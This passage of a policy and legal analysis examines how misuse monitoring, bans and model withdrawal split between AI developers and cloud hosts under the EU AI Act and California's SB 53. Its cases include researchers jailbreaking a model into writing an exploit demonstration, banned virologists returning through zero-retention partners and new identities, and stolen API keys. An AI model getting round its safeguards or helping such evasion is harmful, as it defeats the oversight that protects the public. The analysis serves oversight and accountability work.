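High-risk biology grants would fit the current system less well, because each covers one project for six months, while a CVP tier covers a cloud account and has no published expiry date. A laboratory could open a separate account for each project, and Anthropic could end each grant after six months, but the laboratory would have to keep its other work out of that account.

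Evidence of permission also differs between cybersecurity and biology. An in-house red team confirms that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test in advance, and a reviewer could check that with the systems' owner. Nobody can give comparable permission on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect. A biosafety committee can approve an experiment and its precautions, but its approval wouldn't show that Claude's answer was safe to release.

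The rule for managed services would also protect less in biology. Repaired code delivered to a security client is designed to close a weakness, but a biology client might receive a protein design or a method for growing a virus, which could itself be dangerous.

Cybersecurity is least useful as a model for biology when it comes to human review, especially on Bedrock. A bank's security team can often find out in an hour whether a colleague had planned a penetration test. A drug company's security team may not know whether a question about viral growth belongs to an approved vaccine project or goes well beyond it. EFS would send them the alert, and they would need a virologist to read the transcript, preferably one who doesn't work on the project.

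## Withdrawing a model or banning a user across several channels

When several companies control access to a model, a single company may be unable to withdraw it or ban a user on its own. In 2024 Microsoft found thieves using its customers' access keys to make abusive images, and eventually took them to court. In 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform for virologists, but the operator was back within days. A few weeks later, in June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models everywhere.

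### Friday 12 June 2026

Three days after Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, American officials spent hours trying to persuade the company to take the model down. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to remove Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Fable was still online when the formal order arrived that afternoon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time as 5:21 p.m.

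The order was an export control that barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Americans could still have used Fable legally, but Anthropic cut them off too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A name and a payment card don't establish citizenship, and one business account may serve thousands of employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls for checking nationality.

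Amazon runs Bedrock, so Anthropic couldn't switch the models off there and asked Amazon to do it. AWS told customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, according to the copy of its notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Another outage tracker, Pingoru, gives the time of the notice as 01:26 UTC on 13 June in its copy, *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). That was 9:26 p.m. on Friday in Washington, four hours and five minutes after the order. Axios reports that users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., so Bedrock customers probably lost it at about the same time as everyone else.

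Amazon could act quickly because it only had to disable two models for everybody, which required no customer list and no judgement about anyone's conduct. Amazon would also have been unable to comply with a request to block only foreigners, since it knows which companies hold its accounts but presumably not the citizenship of every employee who uses them.

The trackers list the notice under Bedrock's Northern Virginia region, although the withdrawal applied everywhere. A customer with alerts set only for Stockholm, the other region where Bedrock then offered Fable, might have missed the notice.

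### Who found the problem, and who heard about it

Amazon's own researchers had found the weakness by prompting Fable in a way that got round its safeguards. The model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says the directive came after the government became aware of the researchers' report.

A company that sells Fable had therefore discovered the problem, and the government acted on it before Anthropic had a clear account of the government's concern. On the evening of the order, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive, but the letter contained no specifics. It is unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic or the government first, and an Amazon spokesperson told Axios that the company doesn't share details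 of such discussions.

Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. It later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. It argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But if the tests were sound, the suspension removed very little capability, because an attacker could have got the same help from a weaker model still on sale.

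Anthropic afterwards promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the draft, a jailbreak scores higher the more it adds to what existing tools can do, the more kinds of attack it works for, the less effort an attacker needs, and the more easily other people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first criterion. The scale should help a cloud provider judge how urgent a finding is, but the provider would still need to know whom to contact first.

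### Bringing the models back

Mythos 5 returned first, for a set of American organisations that the government approved on 26 June. Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports. Anthropic restored Fable to its own apps and API on 1 July and promised to restore it for cloud customers as soon as possible, but gave no date.

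The wait was very short for at least some Bedrock customers. In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a Japanese engineer describes getting an answer from Fable at 15:50 Tokyo time on 1 July (2:50 a.m. in Washington). Anthropic gave only the date on which it restored first-party access, so first-party customers may have had no head start.

But Fable didn't return to every part of Bedrock at once. The engineer could call the model through a group of American regions, but he got errors when he tried the option that can send requests to regions around the world. Bedrock's newer interface returned a message in all five regions he tried saying that the model didn't exist. A company whose software used that interface would still have been without Fable, even though Amazon's model list marked it as active.

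Restoring a model can also take more work than withdrawing it. Anthropic spent the suspension training a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Every platform needed that classifier before it could offer Fable again on the terms Anthropic had worked out with the government. The Japanese engineer listed the classifier among the changes on Bedrock, but he was repeating Anthropic's announcement and didn't test it. Amazon's researchers could check it more easily because they knew the technique.

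### The virologists' platform

The second case involved a much smaller group, and Anthropic had far more trouble keeping them out. Anthropic describes the case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released on 10 September according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. The research was dual-use, and the applicants, who appeared to be civilians, planned to do it at a military institute. Anthropic opened an investigation even though the classifier had blocked every exchange about the project.

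Anthropic found an intermediary platform that served dozens of life scientists working in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform disguised where its requests came from and used a service with zero data retention, so there was no stored text to review. Its developers also used Claude through other accounts, outside that service. Anthropic writes that the grant request "would have normally" gone through the platform, which suggests that this one arrived by another route. If so, Anthropic discovered the platform partly because someone didn't use it for this request.

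Anthropic banned every account it could connect to the operation. It worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the requests, and notified government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator had access again within days. Within weeks the developers were working from consumer subscriptions registered to new identities, and the platform's scientists were still reaching Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit some of its written results.

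Anthropic doesn't name those partners, so readers can't tell whether they included any of the three large clouds. Anthropic could close accounts it recognised on its own service, but the partners controlled the access that remained after the ban, so stopping the scientists also required the partners to recognise them and act.

The platform's developers said their academic customers disliked being blocked, which gave the developers a commercial reason to keep going. They changed the service to pass sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. A complete ban by Anthropic would therefore have cut those researchers off from Claude, but they might still have gotten the answers they wanted from the other models.

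### How much the biology report establishes

Another of the five biology cases Anthropic reports also involved an intermediary. A reseller was using a single Anthropic account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus. Anthropic says it banned the users in all five cases, but doesn't say what the reseller's other customers had been doing.

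The remaining cases concern individual researchers. One planned experiments on bird flu in thousands of messages over several weeks, using some of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that Claude had given mostly clerical help with analysis and study design. The other two worked on venoms and toxins. The classifier allowed most of that work because it was designed to keep novices from making known weapons.

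Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure what the scientists intended, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Common Dreams quotes an NBC News report that in each case Anthropic suspected deliberate concealment, ties to a government or military in a country it had banned, or both. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers meant harm or that the cases are evidence that Claude is making a biological attack imminent.

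The bans themselves often rested on simpler grounds. For the venom and toxin researchers, Anthropic cites its rule against use from unsupported regions, so it did not have to prove that a particular toxin project was dangerous, which might have been impossible. The rule would not cover a researcher doing the same work in a supported country.

Anthropic concludes that AI companies need to vet institutions and keep some records to offer advanced biology safely. It had already adopted both policies, was defending them to unhappy customers, and chose which cases to publish. Still, the first case is good evidence for keeping records. Anthropic identified the platform from activity outside the zero-retention service, and the scientists afterwards kept their access through zero-retention services.

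### Stolen keys on Azure

Microsoft had a clearer view of its problem because it runs Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models, and issues the keys that customers use to call them. On a Friday in July 2024, its AI incident team noticed that someone had stolen a customer's key and was using it to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, Microsoft says, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

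The stolen keys belonged to ordinary Azure customers who had left them exposed in public. Closing those customers' accounts would have punished the victims. Revoking a key is much more precise, because it locks out the thief while the owner can replace the key and carry on, but it only works once someone notices the theft. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes extortionists who used one stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

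Revoking keys one by one couldn't stop a group that kept finding new ones and reselling the access. Microsoft took the case to a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, about five months after the abuse was first discovered (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024). The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. When the court papers became public in January 2025, Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, expected the seizure to help identify the people involved and show how they made money (Masada, *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*).

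It also helped by provoking the group's members. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes some blaming one another in emails to the company's lawyers and others posting the lawyers' personal details online. By 27 February 2025 Microsoft could name four defendants, living in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names in case of criminal charges, and was preparing referrals to police in several countries.

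Microsoft also had to contact people who had never been its customers, telling the victims it could identify about the images and the lawsuit. It helped the customers whose keys had leaked improve their security.

Microsoft's legal claims, still allegations at this stage, covered computer intrusion, circumvention of copyright protections, trademarks and racketeering, plus two claims under Virginia law. Several depend on the defendants having broken in. If an approved customer used its own account for something forbidden, Microsoft would probably have to rely mainly on the contract.

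OpenAI developed the image model but isn't a party to the suit. Microsoft didn't need OpenAI to join, because Microsoft held the keys and ran the computers. It didn't control other companies' services, and in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) it alleges that the group also had what appeared to be stolen Google keys and used several other companies' AI services. Seizing a shared website could help all of these companies, while revoking an Azure key protected only Azure.

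### Ban one user or cut off the platform?

The group that Microsoft sued was a kind of intermediary, since it resold access to other people. Microsoft's amended complaint lists seven alleged end users by number. Four had made abusive images, while the other three didn't appear to have broken Microsoft's content rules. Microsoft sued all seven because, in its view, none of them had a right to use the service. It could cut off the whole operation without worrying about whose work it interrupted.

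The choice is much harder when the platform is honest. Imagine a platform with 60 laboratories as customers, one of which starts asking dangerous questions. If Anthropic can tell the laboratories apart, it can block that one. If it can see only the platform's account, it has to leave the account open or cut off all 60. Suppose it suspends the platform for 30 days and the guilty laboratory finds another way in after three, much as the virologists' platform did. The guilty laboratory loses three days of access, while the other 59 lose a combined 1,770. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why suspending an honest platform is a poor way to stop a determined user. Suspension makes sense if the danger is grave and immediate, or if the platform won't cooperate.

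Anthropic would usually do better to give the platform a short deadline to find the user. Meanwhile, it could apply a stricter biology filter to the whole platform, which would let the other laboratories continue their programming and statistics. User Profiles, the feature that attaches an identifier to each end customer, would speed up the search.

But all of this relies on the operator being honest. A warning to the people behind the virologists' platform would only have given them time to move. Anthropic therefore has to decide whether to trust the operator before telling it anything, and may have little evidence to judge by. Disguised locations and false account details are useful signs, because a legitimate software company has no obvious reason for either.

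Some intermediaries don't tell their users which model they are using. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of passing almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers believed they were using Moonshot's own Kimi model. Anthropic has good reason to close such accounts, but it has no relationship with the customers and can hardly explain to them why the service has changed.

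Banning one end user on Bedrock would involve at least one more company. If the 60 laboratories used a platform built on Bedrock, Amazon would have to ask the platform who had sent the dangerous questions. Amazon shared Fable customers' text with Anthropic in June 2026 but had stopped by September, so Anthropic might now never learn of the problem. In June Amazon removed two models within hours of the government's order, but such an order requires no evidence about any particular person. To remove one laboratory, Amazon would have to show the platform enough of the flagged traffic to identify the customer.

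Even a successful ban might not last. The laboratory could then apply for an account with Anthropic, which would have no reason to refuse unless Amazon or the platform had passed on the name. Anthropic gave a warning of this kind in May, when it shared its findings about the virologists' platform with other AI companies. Such warnings are easier to justify for an operator that used false identities than for a laboratory that one reviewer found suspicious. That laboratory may have done nothing wrong, and it would need some way to contest the decision with each company that received its name.

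## What the law asks of developers and cloud providers

In the cases so far, contracts and company policies mostly determined who kept the records and who could cut off a user. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) impose further duties for the most capable models, and both place those duties on the developer. A cloud provider that only sells and runs another company's model has few duties under either law, even if it alone holds the evidence of misuse.

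### A poisoning planned on Bedrock

Suppose an employee of a Swedish biotechnology company uses Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock to plan a poisoning. Between 20 January and 28 February 2027 he asks questions that each look like ordinary laboratory work, so the model answers them and the real-time classifier lets them through. On 1 March twelve people become seriously ill. Two days later an Amazon reviewer connects the news with the company's stored requests. Anthropic has never seen those requests and may not know the company is a customer.

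The poisoning is hypothetical, but the record-keeping follows Amazon's 30-day limit for Fable, as of November 2026. On 3 March the reviewer can therefore read back only to about 1 February, and the records of the first twelve days of questions are gone. If nobody had looked until 31 March, there would be no records left from the project.

Under both laws, Anthropic is responsible for assessing this risk in advance, keeping the safeguards working, reporting the poisoning, and answering a regulator's questions about it. However, Anthropic knows the least about what happened.

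### Provider, distributor, deployer

Under the AI Act, a company's duties depend on its role. The definitions below come from *Article 3*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act.

| Role | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Develops an AI system or general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark | Anthropic, for the model |
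| Distributor | Makes an AI system available on the EU market without being its provider or importer | Amazon, but only if it is selling a system |
| Deployer | Uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes | The biotechnology company, if it uses Claude within a system |
| Downstream provider | Provides an AI system that integrates an AI model | A software company that builds a product on Claude, and possibly Amazon |

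A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. Claude Fable is such a model, and a research assistant built on it is a system. The Act defines importers, distributors and deployers only in relation to systems, so these definitions cover a company that resells a finished AI product but not one that resells a model on its own.

The Commission treats access through a programming interface or a cloud service as a way of supplying a model, which suggests that Claude on Bedrock remains a model despite the interface, account controls and storage that Amazon adds. The Act defines a system broadly enough that one could plausibly argue these additions make it a system. Even then, Anthropic would still have the duties for the model, and Amazon would take on whatever duties apply to the system.

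The Act's term "deployer" is also misleading here, because it means something closer to a business user. An engineer would say that Amazon deploys Claude on its servers, but running a model for other people doesn't obviously make Amazon a deployer under the Act.

### When a developer places a model on the market

A company places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. A developer can do this, for example, through an interface, a cloud computing service or a copy on a customer's own machines, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July.

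The guidelines don't cover a service like Bedrock, where one company trains the model and another runs it for paying customers. In the closest example, a developer uploads its model to a repository hosted by someone else and is still the provider. Amazon does much more than store a file, but the legal definition depends on who developed the model and whose name is on it. Amazon didn't develop Claude and doesn't sell it as an Amazon model, so Anthropic should still be the provider.

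When a developer first supplies a model to a downstream company on the EU market, the developer is the model's provider, and the downstream company may be the provider of any system it builds. If the developer supplies the model outside the EU and the downstream company then sells a system in the EU, the developer is normally still the model's provider.

An exception applies when the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU. If an American developer licensed a model to a cloud company for use in the United States only, and the cloud company built it into a product that it sold in Germany, the cloud company would be the model's provider. The exception doesn't apply to Fable, which Amazon has offered from its Stockholm region since June 2026, evidently with Anthropic's agreement.

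Anyone who changes a model enough, including a cloud provider, could also become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its usual measure is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ operations (an invented figure), the modification would need more than 10²⁶.

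If the company changing the model can't know or estimate how much computing power the developer used, a fixed limit applies instead. For a model with systemic risk, that limit is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In this example, that is one-thirtieth of the ordinary limit, so a cloud provider that knows the developer's figure could make a far larger change without becoming a provider.

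Computing power is a poor measure of changes to safeguards. GPT-Rosalind-6 reportedly has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but answers more questions about dangerous biology. A cloud company that loosened a limit this way without permission would use almost no computing power but might make the model much more dangerous. The guidelines call the one-third threshold "indicative", so the company could still count as a provider. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed the threshold. It's also debatable whether switching off an external filter modifies the model at all.

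The guidelines aren't legally binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) calls the guidelines' explanation of "placing on the market" useful but not enough on its own, because companies still have to assess each case. For Claude on Bedrock, the uncertainty mostly concerns Amazon, since Anthropic's status as provider follows from the definition itself.

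### Duties for models with systemic risk

The Act has stricter rules for models that could cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Fable and Astra almost certainly exceed the threshold.

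A developer can argue that its model is an exception to the stricter rules, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as the reason. Anthropic, for example, couldn't avoid those rules because Fable's biology filter blocks most research requests. The filter would instead count towards Anthropic's duty to reduce the risk.

The provider of such a model must test it, including by attacking its safeguards. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. These duties last for the model's whole life, which the Commission interprets as beginning at the start of the main training run and continuing through its use by customers.

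The Commission includes use among the sources of risk that a provider must assess, so in the poisoning case Anthropic can't treat its risk assessment as finished when it hands Fable to Amazon. The guidelines don't require a separate assessment for each sales channel, but an assessment covering only Anthropic's own platform would miss the blind spot on Bedrock that the poisoner used.

Anthropic also has to keep its safeguards effective on computers it doesn't control. The guidelines require measures that are "effective, adequate, and proportionate", but don't specify a classifier or how long to keep prompts. Anthropic can probably rely on Amazon's reviewers if they do the job well. If Amazon installed an outdated classifier or left its alerts unread, Anthropic would still have to explain this to the Commission. Its practical protection is the contract with Amazon, which could require updates,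 audits and timely warnings.

The same difficulty arises with physical security. Anthropic must ensure adequate protection for Bedrock machines that its own staff can't physically access, so it depends on Amazon's security and on whatever evidence of it Amazon provides.

### Who reports the poisoning in Europe?

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, so a case that left twelve people seriously ill would qualify. The definition also covers serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

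Two points could still be disputed. First, the definition refers to a system, while the reporting duty belongs to the provider of a model. On a very literal reading, the poisoner used only a model and no system was involved. That reading would leave model providers with oddly little to report, and the Commission tells them to report serious incidents without drawing the distinction. Second, if Claude gave the man nothing he couldn't have found in a textbook, Anthropic could argue that its model hadn't led to the harm, even indirectly. Making or testing that argument requires reading the conversations, which only Amazon can do.

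Anthropic must report relevant information "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and may also have to inform national authorities. But on 3 March only Amazon knows about the link, and the Commission's list of model duties doesn't require a cloud host to pass it on. If Amazon waits until 20 March to tell Anthropic, it isn't clear that Anthropic has delayed.

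Anthropic's position is weaker than that suggests, because it must track incidents as well as report them. A developer that agrees to sell its model through a service where it would never hear about a poisoning could hardly claim to track incidents there. The sensible reading is that the developer needs a reliable way to find out, such as a contractual promise from the cloud provider. This reading is inferred from the word "track", and no court or official guidance is known to have applied it to a cloud-operated service.

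Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would change this part of the case, because Anthropic would get its own alert. An alert on 15 February wouldn't prove that an incident had occurred, since nobody was ill yet. But after the news of 1 March, Anthropic would have a strong reason to ask questions and would find it much harder to say it had known nothing.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

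The Commission lets developers use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the Act, explains that a developer that opts out of a chapter can't rely on the Code for the duties in that area. The developer must then demonstrate compliance another way, such as by comparing its own measures with those in the Code.

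Signing the Code affects how the Commission supervises a company, but it doesn't create a legal presumption that the company complies. For developers that follow the Code, the Commission plans to focus on whether they keep to it, and signing may lead to lower fines. The AI Office also promised that, from August 2025 until 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they hadn't yet carried out every commitment.

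If Anthropic relied on the Code, the Commission would therefore start by comparing what Anthropic had promised under the safety chapter with what happened on Bedrock during the poisoning. Amazon could sign the Code for models it develops itself, but this wouldn't make it responsible for Claude, because the duties that the Code helps a company meet belong to each model's provider.

### What the Commission can demand

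Developers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fable came out in June 2026, so the full rules applied to it from the start.

Only the Commission can enforce this part of the Act, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. A Swedish regulator that wanted information about Claude could ask the Commission to use its powers, if that was necessary and proportionate to the regulator's own work. The regulator couldn't fine Anthropic under these provisions.

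According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission can request documents and other information from a model's provider, or test the model. It can also require the provider to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, restrict sales or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with €30 billion in turnover could be fined up to €900 million.

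These powers fit a developer that runs its own model much better than they fit Bedrock. The European Commission can request information from "the provider of the general-purpose AI model", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*. The Commission's *Article 91*, which includes the amendments in force by 27 July 2026, also describes requests to model providers. If the Commission asks Anthropic for the poisoner's conversations, Anthropic can truthfully answer that it doesn't have them. The Commission can fine Anthropic for giving incomplete information, but it would be strange to fine it for failing to produce records that its cloud partner won't share. The better charge would be that Anthropic had failed to track incidents or reduce the risk.

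Testing the model wouldn't recover the conversations either. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, officials or independent experts can access the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. They could test whether Fable still answers questions like the poisoner's only if they already knew what he had asked.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models don't give the AI Office a clear right to demand the conversations from Amazon as Claude's host. The Commission could still ask Amazon for them, and Amazon might cooperate. The Commission might also have powers over Amazon for another reason, for instance if Amazon's service counted as an AI system. Police investigating a poisoning can seek records under criminal law, regardless of the Act.

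If Anthropic were ordered to withdraw Fable, it would have to ask Amazon to remove the model from Bedrock, as it did after the American export directive in June 2026. The order would still bind Anthropic, which would risk the fine if Fable stayed on sale.

A downstream provider, such as a company that builds a research assistant on Claude, can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. Amazon may qualify as a downstream provider, but only if it integrates Claude into a system, and it would have little reason to complain about a supplier over records Amazon itself holds. A scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model if a majority of its members agree, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. Members of the public can complain to national regulators about breaches of the Act, though it's unclear whether that right covers complaints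 about models.

### Whom California's law covers

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

SB 53 is clearer about cloud providers than the AI Act is. The statutory text copied in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. That is ten times the European threshold for presuming systemic risk. The definitions don't mention resellers, hosts or distributors.

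Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train their own models. If one of those models passes the threshold, the company is a frontier developer and must follow the law for that model, but that doesn't make it responsible for Claude. The incident rule, for example, covers incidents involving a developer's own frontier models, and Amazon didn't train Claude.

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Anthropic therefore deploys Fable when it supplies the model to Amazon. Amazon also appears to meet this definition when it makes Fable available to its customers, but the duties that come with deployment apply only to frontier developers.

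The strictest requirements apply to frontier developers that, together with companies under common control, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of the model's risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report, and they too must report incidents.

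The law requires a developer to describe its approach and carry it out, but not to apply the same safeguards on every cloud. If a large developer promised in its framework to review flagged requests wherever it sold a model, it would be in breach if it sold the model through a cloud service with no such review. If it wrote instead that cloud partners would do the reviewing, as a careful lawyer would probably advise, the arrangement could be lawful, provided the partners did it.

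Large developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. So broadly claiming that protections apply on every platform is legally riskier than accurately describing the exceptions. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for violations. But Latham & Watkins, in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), interprets the law as imposing no downstream liability on developers, so a victim of the poisoning would presumably have to sue Anthropic under another law.

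### Sixty victims and a 15-day deadline

The poisoning of twelve people probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident in California. The most relevant category is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning a risk that involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done something specific, such as give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical or biological weapon.

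Suppose that the man poisons 60 people. That is enough victims to meet the law's threshold, and they don't have to be in California. Anthropic must still work out whether Claude gave expert-level help and materially contributed to the harm. The law also excludes information that the public could easily have found in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The answers depend on what the conversations contain, so without Amazon's help Anthropic may not be able to tell whether it has an incident to report.

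A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If Amazon discovers an incident on 3 March and tells Anthropic on 20 March, Anthropic's ordinary deadline is 4 April, 32 days after Amazon's discovery. The 15-day period may never start if Amazon doesn't tell Anthropic.

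SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". The state might argue that a developer that leaves monitoring to a cloud provider should be treated as knowing what the provider knows. That argument would be stronger if Amazon monitored on Anthropic's behalf and under its instructions. On Bedrock, Amazon provides the service under its own terms, so the ordinary reading, that only Anthropic's own discovery counts, seems more likely to succeed.

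Amazon would have no duty to report a critical safety incident, even though it would have the best evidence. Members of the public can report these incidents, and an Amazon employee could presumably do so. But the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from frontier developers and only "may" review those from the public.

The table compares how the two laws apply to the poisoning. In the Amazon row, "No" refers only to the rules for frontier and general-purpose models, and other laws may apply.

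| Question | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess the risk and keep safeguards working? | Anthropic, throughout the model's life | Anthropic, under its own published framework |
| Are 12 serious illnesses reportable? | Yes, if the AI led to them | Probably not |
| Are 60? | Yes, if the AI led to them | Yes, if Claude materially contributed expert-level help |
| How fast must Anthropic report? | Without undue delay | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger |
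| Must Amazon report, or tell Anthropic? | No | No |
| Who enforces the duties? | The European Commission, through its AI Office | California's Attorney General |

Most of the real cases would have fallen outside California's reporting rule. Anthropic reported no injuries from the virologists' platform. The thieves on Azure made abusive images, which caused harm but not the kind of catastrophe that SB 53 describes. The law's cyberattack category doesn't cover attacks that a model carries out under meaningful human supervision, so the extortionists with a stolen AI key may also have fallen outside the reporting rule, depending on how much they left to the model.

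Even the theft of a model from a cloud provider might not be reportable. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone copied Fable from Amazon's servers but hadn't yet hurt anyone with it, the law's reporting deadline wouldn't apply. Large developers must describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, but it is unclear whether that includes the weights of a model that is sold to the public but can't be downloaded. The European duty to protect a model's physical infrastructure covers this situation more directly.

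California could change its thresholds. By 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. The statute requires its recommendations to keep those definitions focused on companies developing models at the frontier, so the review isn't an obvious way to extend the law to cloud hosts.

### Other states, and a rule for cloud companies

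California was the first state with a law of this kind. New York was still considering its own when California's governor signed SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. California's definitions don't determine how New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 treats a cloud reseller. For the poisoning, it matters whether each state's law covers only the company that trained the model or also one that offers it to customers, and how the law words its incident rule. A deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident leaves the same gap as California's, but a duty on anyone who operates the model would reach Amazon.

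In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud infrastructure companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Such a rule would apply to the company that owns the computers, so Amazon would have duties whether or not it had trained a model. But it's uncertain whether access to Claude on Bedrock would count as infrastructure. Someone who rents a server chooses what software to run on it, while a Bedrock customer sends text to a model that Amazon has already installed. A definition written for rented servers could easily leave out Bedrock.

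An identity check would also have done little to prevent the poisoning. The Swedish company was genuine, and Amazon could have verified its name, address and payment details without learning anything about the employee or his plans. A check would be more useful against operations like the virologists' platform, whose developers came back under new identities.

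## Proposals for dividing responsibility between developers and clouds

Under European and Californian law, Anthropic would have to explain the poisoning planned on Bedrock, but Amazon would hold the conversations it would need to do so. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes accountability as one party giving an account of its actions to another, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. Anthropic could face those consequences, but it couldn't give much of the account that this definition requires.

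One proposal is to keep the developer responsible on every channel and expect it to get the information it needs. Another is to make the cloud provider responsible, because it runs the service and knows the customer. A third is for the companies to share responsibility under a written division of tasks. Most academic work on clouds and AI is older than the disputes of 2026 and concerns companies that rent computers to train models, so applying it to Claude on Bedrock takes some inference.

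### If the developer answers everywhere

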